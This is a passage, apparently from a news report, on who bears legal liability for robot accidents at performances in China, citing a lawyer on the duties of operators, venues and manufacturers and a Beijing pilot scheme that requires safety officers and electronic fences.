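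Chinese law currently puts more of the burden on venues. The lawyer Luo Sikai told Hu that in a case like Xiangyang's, the company running the show would be directly liable, the museum would have a supplementary duty, and the manufacturer would be liable only if someone proved a defect. After a road accident, the police issue a finding of responsibility, but no authority does this for robot accidents, so families have to negotiate or go to court. A development zone in Beijing has begun a pilot scheme for commercial robot performances that requires a safety officer at each show and, at fixed venues, an electronic fence that keeps the robots inside their area.
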